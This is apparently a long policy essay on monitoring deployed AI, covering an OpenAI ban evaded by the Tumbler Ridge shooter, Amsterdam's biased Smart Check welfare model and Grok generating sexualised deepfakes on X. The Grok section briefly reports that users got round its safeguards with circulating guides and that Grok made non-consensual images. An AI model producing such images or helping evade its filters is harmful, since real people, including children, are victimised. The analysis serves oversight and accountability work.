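The ban hadn't kept her off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban can deprive a hacker of a tool, but someone planning a shooting doesn't need a chatbot. If the ban works, the company also can no longer see what the person does next. When a company bans someone for violent content, it should therefore have to search for other accounts, decide then whether to tell the police, and record its reasons.

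Within weeks OpenAI had changed its policy. Under the new rules, it would have reported the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). But any company can set a threshold that catches a case it already knows about. To judge the new threshold, the public would need to know how many other people OpenAI reports to the police under it, and how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

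British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province is suing over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has yet applied a duty to notify the authorities to an AI company, and the claims remain untested (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable given what OpenAI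 knew then.

The case for a low threshold is that the company may be the only one who knows, and a mistaken report does less harm than a missed massacre. But mistaken reports would be far more common than missed massacres. If the invented service sent all 186 of its remaining cases to the police, about 100 would concern harmless people. Some might be writing fiction, and others might be in distress, and officers at the door might badly frighten them. Police who receive too many such reports will start to skim them.

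A sensible threshold for referring a user to the police would depend on details that make a threat credible, such as a named person or place, access to a weapon, or a date. One of these might be enough if the rest of the conversation is alarming. Staff experienced in assessing threats should decide, and they should be able to ask the police for advice without first naming the user. Companies should also publish the general rule. Google says it works with law enforcement "when appropriate" and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so users learn very little about the rule. These referrals are separate from legal incident reports, which go to regulators and often come after the harm.

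### Adding new misuse scenarios to the assessment

Anthropic added the 2025 attack pattern to its own harm policies. Companies that build on a model can do something similar with the published reports, even though most of the cases will have nothing to do with them. The software company behind the CV tool and the garden chain might add these invented entries to their assessments:

| Source of the idea | New scenario | Signal | Response |
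|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys, in Anthropic's 2026 report | A criminal uses the software company's key to run other work on the language model | Requests to the model exceed the number expected from CVs received by 5% in a day | The security lead replaces the key within an hour and informs the model's developer |
| Invented personas, in OpenAI's June report | A fraudster applies for jobs under many false names | Ten or more CVs in a week share the same phone number or work history | A recruiter checks the applicants' identities before any interview |
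| The Tumbler Ridge case | An applicant threatens a member of staff | A recruiter reads a threat in an application or email | The head of recruitment decides the same day whether to call the police, and records why |

The software company would record the first scenario as an unintended use, since a thief is not an intended user. This scenario is also the easiest to monitor. The company knows how many CVs it receives and roughly how many requests each one needs, so it can spot extra traffic without reading the CVs. It can test the alarm by sending extra requests itself.

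The second scenario needs more care because fraud is rare and honest applicants resemble one another. The signal does not include similar wording because many people now write their CVs with the same chatbots. Two family members may share a phone number, but ten applicants rarely will. Even when ten do, the recruiter should check identities before rejecting anyone.

The third can't wait for a monthly review. It also shouldn't depend on the CV tool, because the software company designed that tool to score work experience, and it may give a threatening letter a good score.

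Published reports can be slow to reveal new scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from as early as December 2025, so a company that relied on it could have learned of a new kind of key theft nine months late. The software company should ask the model's developer to warn it directly about any suspicious use of its key, and give the developer a contact who answers at night.

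## Unfair treatment: Amsterdam's trial of a welfare fraud model

Detecting unfair treatment usually requires comparing groups, because a single refusal or investigation rarely shows that a system is unfair. A developer can sometimes spot a hacker, by contrast, from one account's activity. Amsterdam compared groups before and during a trial of Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city also shared its code, documents and results with Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which published their investigation in June 2025.

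### What the model was for

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to a city policy adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review.

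Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial selection of cases to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

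Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which characteristics raised a score.

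### Approvals and an objection

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, records several assessments made beforehand, including one each on data protection, human rights and the impact of AI. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every application was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

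The city went ahead anyway. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a city web page on openresearch.amsterdam, later credited the Council with "valuable input" but didn't mention that the Council had asked the city to stop. The city abolished the Council in January 2024. The official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Elected city councillors also had little influence, because they learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

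### Two measures of unfairness

To check for bias, the city measured the share of people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This wrongful-flag rate is what Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share". If the model scores 1,000 women and flags 100 who did nothing wrong, the women's rate is 10%. The city wanted the rate to be equal across groups, so that each would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

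Another common measure, the false discovery rate, is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. If the model flagged 250 women, 100 of them wrongly, the false discovery rate for women is 40%. When the rate differs between groups, a flag is stronger evidence against someone in the group with the lower rate.

The two measures can give opposite results, as they did for the first version of Smart Check. The table converts percentages from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

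| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. By the false discovery rate it was unfair to Dutch ones, because flags against them were wrong more often. (Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so these figures are a better guide to the measures than to everyday practice.)

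If the city had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 and kept the 353 correct ones, the wrongful-flag rates would have matched. But the non-Dutch false discovery rate would have fallen to 28%, widening the gap on that measure from 6 to 12 percentage points. Both gaps can close only if the model flags the same share of each group or makes no wrongful flags. If it flags equal shares and one group makes more errors in its applications, the model will miss a larger share of that group's errors.

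The city argued that the false discovery rate mainly measured efficiency, while the measure it had chosen captured the harm to vulnerable groups. That choice was reasonable for a system whose main harm is a needless investigation, but it was still a choice between values, and a different one would have led to a different verdict on the same model.

### The first model and its correction

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

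The city also examined its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and error.

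After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that the model could be fair to migrants on average and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

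### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the Algorithm Register had announced it for April to July. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. An enforcement employee first checked whether each flagged application deserved one, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

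The table shows which groups were more likely to face a wrongful flag at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | The city made no correction |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely as theirs to uncover a real problem. Accounts differ on how the city made this comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city compared the model with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, and changes in who applied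 could explain part of the difference.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

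The city's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists its advantages, including that it selects applications better than staff do. The entry omits the pilot's finding that it did not.

### Why a model that passed its tests failed in use

One reason is that the training data didn't resemble ordinary applications. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A hypothetical model might catch 70% of applications with errors and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications contain errors, it flags 350 correctly and 100 wrongly. If only 70 contain errors, it flags 49 correctly and 186 wrongly, so most of its flags are mistakes.

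Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

Changes in who applied may explain some of that. The test used applications from 2021 and 2022, and the people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have had different housing, incomes or reasons for applying. A correction that balances two groups in one year can overcorrect in another. The labels may also have contributed, because the city admitted that staff judged subjectively what was worth investigating. In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, so the difference may come partly from how staff judged the flagged cases.

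Chance may also have affected both the reassuring test and the alarming pilot. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it calculated totals on its own computers, and Lighthouse Reports published those. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results, though the main findings stayed the same.

### What the city could not know about other applicants

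The city learned whether an application was correct mainly by investigating it. If Smart Check gave an application a low score and a caseworker approved it, nobody examined the applicant's bank statements, so errors could go undetected. Staff could still refer unflagged applications for investigation, but only if something struck them as odd.

The wrongful-flag rate can be calculated fairly well despite this gap, because it requires only the number of wrongly flagged people and the size of each group. The false discovery rate doesn't require data on unflagged people either. But the city couldn't count the errors the model missed, so it couldn't tell whether the model missed more in one group than in another.

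The same gap affects training, because Smart Check was trained on data about people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect single mothers, the data would contain many errors by single mothers and few by people who had never attracted attention. Training the model on cases it later flagged would repeat the problem, since most of the new data would come from the kinds of people it already flagged.

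A city can check for errors the model missed by investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications. However, most of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong. If 3% of these applications contain errors, 100 random checks would find about three, far too few to compare groups. A lighter check, such as asking for one missing document, would be less intrusive but would also find fewer errors.

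### How long a fair comparison takes

Even wrongful flags take time to count. In an invented example, a city wants to find out whether its model wrongly flags 10% of men and 15% of women. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). A standard formula gives the number of people it needs in each group:

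n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With 100 applicants a week, half of them women, the city needs about 14 weeks, plus the time its investigators take to finish. The next table shows variations of this example.

| Wrongful-flag rates | Groups | People needed | Time at 100 applicants a week |
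|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | Equal size | About 60 in each | Just over a week |
| 10% and 15% | Equal size | About 680 in each | 14 weeks |
| 10% and 12.5% | Equal size | About 2,500 in each | 50 weeks |
| 10% and 15% | One group is a tenth of applicants | About 400 in the smaller group | 40 weeks |

A city that collects data continuously will therefore notice a disaster within days, but it may need most of a year to establish a moderate bias against a small group. For de Zwart's example of migrant women, who might be one applicant in twenty, it could take a year and a half. If the supplier updates the model every month, no version will be in use long enough for the city to judge it. Since July 2026 the EU has given organisations a wider legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, but gathering enough cases from a small group will still take as long.

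Checking more often doesn't solve the problem. If the city tests its accumulated results every week at the 5% level, it has roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm during the 14 weeks. It could use a stricter threshold for the weekly checks and keep the 5% level for the final test.

Amsterdam's own finding that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men can't by itself rule out chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about one time in thirty.

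How much certainty to require is a political question as well as a statistical one, because waiting for it harms the people who are wrongly investigated in the meantime. Amsterdam's audit office raised this question in 2023. In its reply that October, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the city's executive agreed to discuss the question with the city council, evaluate algorithms periodically and approve high-risk ones itself.

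### Fairness checks elsewhere

Other public bodies have often done less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers has piloted GeoMatch, an algorithm that helps decide where in the country refugees will live. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes a report that warned of "a high risk of discrimination" because some variables related to ethnicity. The pilot went ahead despite this warning, much as Smart Check did after the Participation Council's letter.

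Even a careful comparison of groups may not show whether a model discriminates in the legal sense. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far numerical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A court may ask whether a difference between groups is justified, and error rates cannot show this. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, published by the university's news site Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If so, tests before release can reduce the risk, but somebody still has to check the results once the model is in use.

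### Whether the monitoring worked

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam did what an impact assessment is meant to do. It predicted a harm, chose a measure, checked real results and ended the project when they were bad. The trial affected at most 1,600 applicants and cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The childcare benefits scandal, by comparison, lasted six years.

The dates weaken this reading a little, because the pilot ended in August or September and Groot Wassink announced his decision in late November. Monitoring therefore prevented an extension, but it doesn't seem to have protected anyone who applied during the pilot.

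De Zwart and the Participation Council think the city should never have started the trial. De Zwart considers it wrong in principle to judge people by data on past behaviour, and no bias test can resolve that objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, asked whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person. The Council's argument about proportion is less decisive, because caseworkers already screened every application and the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations. But the trial would have been worth the risk only if the model worked, and the Council was right to doubt that.

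The city could have tested the model further without taking that risk. It had already run the first version on old applications, without consequences for anyone. It could have run the corrected version the same way on the applications from summer 2023, while caseworkers continued to make the real selection. This would have taken about as long as the pilot and would probably have revealed the excess flags. It would also have let the city compare the model directly with the caseworkers.

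Stopping Smart Check did not end the unfair treatment. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. The city could start by calculating every quarter how often caseworkers wrongly flag people, as it would have done for the model.

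## Harm at scale: sexualised images made with Grok on X

In December 2025, users of the social network X began making sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok. Anyone who opened the site could see the harm, whereas Amsterdam needed a three-month pilot to find out that its corrected model was still unfair. The Grok case is therefore mostly about how quickly a company and its regulators act on evidence they already have.

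xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Musk also owns X, formerly Twitter, which has used Grok in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can address Grok in a public post, and it replies publicly.

### From launch to restrictions

Grok gained a new image-editing feature in late December 2025, according to Briefly's news digest *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs, mostly women but also some children.

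| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | xAI adds the editing feature; first reports of abuse |
| Start of January 2026 | X warns users not to prompt Grok for illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain its safeguards |
| 7 January | A German news site reports that Grok is still making such images |
| 9 January | X and xAI reply to Ofcom |
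| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 15 January | Ofcom confirms that X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
| 7 May | EU negotiators agree on a ban |
| 14 October | Ofcom's investigation reaches the decision stage |
| 2 December | The EU ban starts to apply |

X first responded by warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, in a statement partly reproduced in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning did not change the tool itself, and *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images. About two weeks after the warning,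 X said that the Grok account could no longer make them.

The new restrictions were incomplete. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have dated from before January, but guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation, without giving its date, in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented. By October, Ofcom had disclosed further restrictions on Grok.

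### How many images

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, produced the best-documented early evidence. Its researcher Paul Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. TechTarget reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

These percentages show what people used Grok for, but they don't give a total. They also don't measure the rate of abuse, because a person in minimal attire may be invented, may have consented, or may have been wearing a swimsuit in the original photograph. Still, an outsider using only public posts could establish within about a week that a large part of the tool's output was sexualised.

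Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and Vergnolle doesn't explain how the group reached it. Ofcom and the Commission are more careful and write only that some of the content "may amount to" such material, because whether it does is a legal question about each image.

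Outsiders usually have to estimate totals from samples, which is imprecise for rare content. If reviewers examine 2,000 of a million images and find ten of a particular kind, their best estimate is 5,000 in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 2,400 to 9,200. The companies that run Grok and X had both the requests and the images and could have searched all of them instead of relying on a sample, but neither appears to have published a count.

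### The risk assessment X owed the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places extra duties on "very large" platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies the duties at issue as those in Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

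A platform must carry out this assessment every year and before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The second duty matters most here, because a yearly assessment could have fallen months before or after the editing feature launched, whereas one done before launch should have made somebody at X ask what users would do with it. The platform is the first to judge whether a new function is critical, much as US agencies decide for themselves whether a use of AI is high-impact.

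Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. The earliest may predate Grok's arrival on the platform, but at least one later report does not. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate.

That rating may have been defensible for a site where people upload pictures. If it relied on fingerprints of known abuse images, Grok had undermined it by making new images. According to Vergnolle, however, X's reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access. Age checks do not protect a child whose photograph someone else has posted.

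Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that X had to assess it even if X argues that it is a separate product, because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system". This seems right at least for the Grok account that posts pictures on X itself. The conclusion matters more since July 2026, because the European Parliament and Council now treat the DSA risk assessment as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of that assessment, regulators lack this starting point, although the AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

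### Two investigations without a decision

*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes an investigation into whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's critical functions. The second question should be fairly easy to answer, since the Commission would have received the report. The case was still open in early December 2026.

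A decision about Meta gives some idea of how the Commission judges these assessments. On 3 December it found provisionally that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from fraudulent advertisements. It criticised Meta for not examining specific tactics that fraudsters use repeatedly, and for learning too little over four annual reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest this. But if the Commission considers a report inadequate because it names a risk without examining the tactics, it should judge a report that omits the tool altogether more harshly. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

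The process is also slow. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a provisional finding. At that pace, X would receive one in the second half of 2028.

Ofcom was faster at the start, opening its investigation a week after first contacting X (Ofcom, 2026). British law also requires X to update its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. After nine months, the regulator moved on to deciding whether X broke the law. It has dropped the part of the investigation about age checks on pornography, because X improved them, and kept the parts about illegal content and complaints. X can respond to a provisional decision before Ofcom makes a final one.

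British law also left a gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. The Act could therefore cover an image that Grok posted on X but not the same image made in a private chat. Data protection law may fill part of this gap. The UK's Information Commissioner is investigating X and xAI, including whether they built in safeguards against such use of personal data, and the Irish data protection authority has also opened a case, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

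X has shown that it can meet a deadline when a regulator measures its performance. It agreed targets with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly, and it met them in its first quarterly figures. A similar target for images made with Grok would be more useful to victims than a general promise to remove illegal content.

### How X and xAI explain it

X mainly argues that the person who asks for an illegal image is responsible for it. The company promised to suspend such users permanently and report illegal output to the police, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Musk accused critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship". X also cites the restrictions it has since introduced.

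The argument about users is partly right, because someone who uses a chatbot to make an image of a neighbour undressed has done something wrong. Since 6 February 2026, British law has made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to request one. Punishment works less well when thousands of people can make these images by typing one sentence. Account suspensions also come after the image exists, and often after strangers have copied it.

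Ofcom judges whether a platform has suitable safeguards and leaves decisions about individual posts to the platform, which weakens the censorship argument. Musk has more reason to worry about a court order blocking X in the UK, because it would stop many people who had never used Grok from posting there. Ofcom acknowledges that such an order would affect freedom of expression and must meet a strict legal test.

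X's fullest explanation is probably in its letter of 9 January. Ofcom appears to have refused a freedom of information request for the letter, citing a legal exemption, so the public can't compare what X told the regulator with what X did.

### Unforeseen, unseen or ignored

A company can fail to stop a harm because it didn't foresee the harm, didn't notice it, or noticed it and did too little. Each failure needs a different remedy.

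X and xAI could have foreseen this harm, because apps that undress people in photographs already existed and Ofcom had fined the operator of one over its age checks. Yet X's annual reports did not assess Grok. An internal document may have assessed it, but the launch would then be harder to defend, because somebody would have warned the company.

Grok's images were public, and X's own warning shows that it knew about the problem by the start of January, so failure to notice can explain only the first few days. The companies may well have been slow to notice before then. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Even with three people, keeping one on duty around the clock would require each to work 56 hours a week, and this feature came out over Christmas. X also has other moderators,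 however, so the size of that team only partly reflects the companies' capacity to notice the problem.

The evidence is strongest for the third failure, at least from 5 January. By then X knew about the problem, people had complained publicly and a regulator had set a deadline, yet X took about ten more days to announce measures meant to stop Grok from making the images. It could have switched off the editing of photographs of people while it worked on a better solution. Legitimate users would have lost a feature they had only had for a week or two.

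More monitoring would therefore have helped less than a proper assessment before launch and a rule about when to switch the feature off. Vergnolle argues that the companies removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. A lawsuit also alleges that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails". A court or regulator would have to test these claims about motive and design against internal records.

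### The two new bans

The EU changed its law to ban sexualised AI deepfakes before either regulator had decided its case. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Commission hadn't proposed such a ban, and the Parliament brought it into the negotiations. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links the agreement to the worldwide outrage over Grok. The bans are part of the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and started to apply about eleven months after the first complaints.

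The first ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, except for purposes that national law recognises as legitimate, which can include police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

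A provider breaks these rules if it sells a system intended for such material. It also breaks them if three conditions are all met:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable result that users can reproduce.
- They can do so without significant technical modification of the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

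The second route is the relevant one for a general image generator like Grok. Euronews (2026) described the May agreement as making developers directly responsible if people use their models for non-consensual nudes. The final text is milder, because a provider with good safeguards doesn't break the law just because a user gets past them. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for something similar in April, a ban covering only systems without adequate safeguards.

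The regulation's preamble suggests that those safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider also has to consider foreseeable ways around them, so it would be hard to justify ignoring a guide like those Clubic describes. The publisher of an open-weight model can't fix copies that others have downloaded, and the preamble allows for this by asking for "reasonable" corrections.

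If the bans had applied in January, X's threat to punish users would probably not have been enough to satisfy them, because users could get the images just by asking in plain language and the misuse was public. The threat might have counted as one safeguard among several.

### What the bans leave out

AlgorithmWatch also asked for continuous monitoring and reporting mechanisms. The Parliament and Council put this less firmly: providers must correct misuse that someone has "observed or reported", but the article doesn't expressly require them to look for it. According to the preamble, providers that run their systems through a website or platform "could" include ways to follow and report misuse among their safeguards. As with the AI Act's incident reports, a provider that monitors less has less to act on, although it can't ignore reports from victims and researchers.

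The ban on intimate images also excludes some of what angered the public about Grok. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if their intimate parts aren't visible and they aren't engaged in sexual activity, so many of the pictures that AI Forensics counted as "minimal attire" could fall outside it. Lawmakers had to allow for swimwear advertising and virtual fitting rooms, but a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake picture of her in a bikini may find the exclusion hard to accept. Other laws, including data protection law, may still help her.

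Private users mostly fall under criminal law, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. INHOPE, which represents the hotlines that deal with these images, also points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the bans don't remove images already in circulation.

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new law or should have enforced the DSA vigorously. For Grok on X, the DSA already required an assessment and effective safeguards, so a quick decision under it might have achieved as much as a new law. But the DSA regulates platforms, and many undressing apps aren't very large platforms or part of one. The AI Act can reach the companies that make these apps, but it will still need enforcement. A day after the bans began to apply, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI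 ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has started by asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services.

### Planning a fast response

An impact assessment for an image generator should state who can switch a feature off, and on what evidence. In an invented example, a photo-editing service receives 2,000 requests a day for banned images, and its filters stop 99% of them, so 20 images a day get through. At 6 p.m. one Friday, a new trick for evading the filters spreads online. The filters now stop only 90% of the requests, and 200 images a day get through.

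About 525 images will get out by 9 a.m. on Monday if only office staff can pause the feature, compared with about 17 if an on-call employee can pause it within two hours. The filters won't alert staff, because they don't recognise these requests. The service needs a separate signal, such as a second model that checks finished images or a button that lets victims report a picture without opening an account.

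The employee on call also needs permission to pause photo editing without asking a manager. A mistaken pause makes editing unavailable for a few hours, while a victim can't get a picture back once others have saved it. The service could set the rule in advance, for example by pausing all edits of photographs of people after five confirmed cases in an hour. It should also avoid launching such a feature in the last week of December, when the people who would have to switch it off are on holiday.

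## What practitioners told NIST about monitoring deployed AI

A rule for pausing a feature helps only if staff can spot the problem and know who may act on it. In 2025, practitioners told NIST they had trouble with both. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies. It describes problems and sets no requirements.

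### How NIST gathered the evidence

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal participants, another had 26 invited outsiders, and the third had 157 people. That adds up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The team also reviewed 87 papers that described real cases of monitoring or offered ways to measure AI in use.

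Two reviewers sorted the statements by type of monitoring. They also separated neglected topics from known obstacles and unsettled questions. For example, they put the question "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" under functionality. The team had drafted the categories from the first 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models, and revised them after hearing from participants.

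This method is good for finding out what people struggle with, including problems that a questionnaire might have left out. It can't show how common or harmful each problem is. Some findings rest on a single remark, and a problem that ten people mention may do less damage than one that only one hospital has noticed. The findings also depend on who took part. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role. An employer that had never thought of monitoring its CV tool is unlikely to have attended.

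### Six kinds of monitoring

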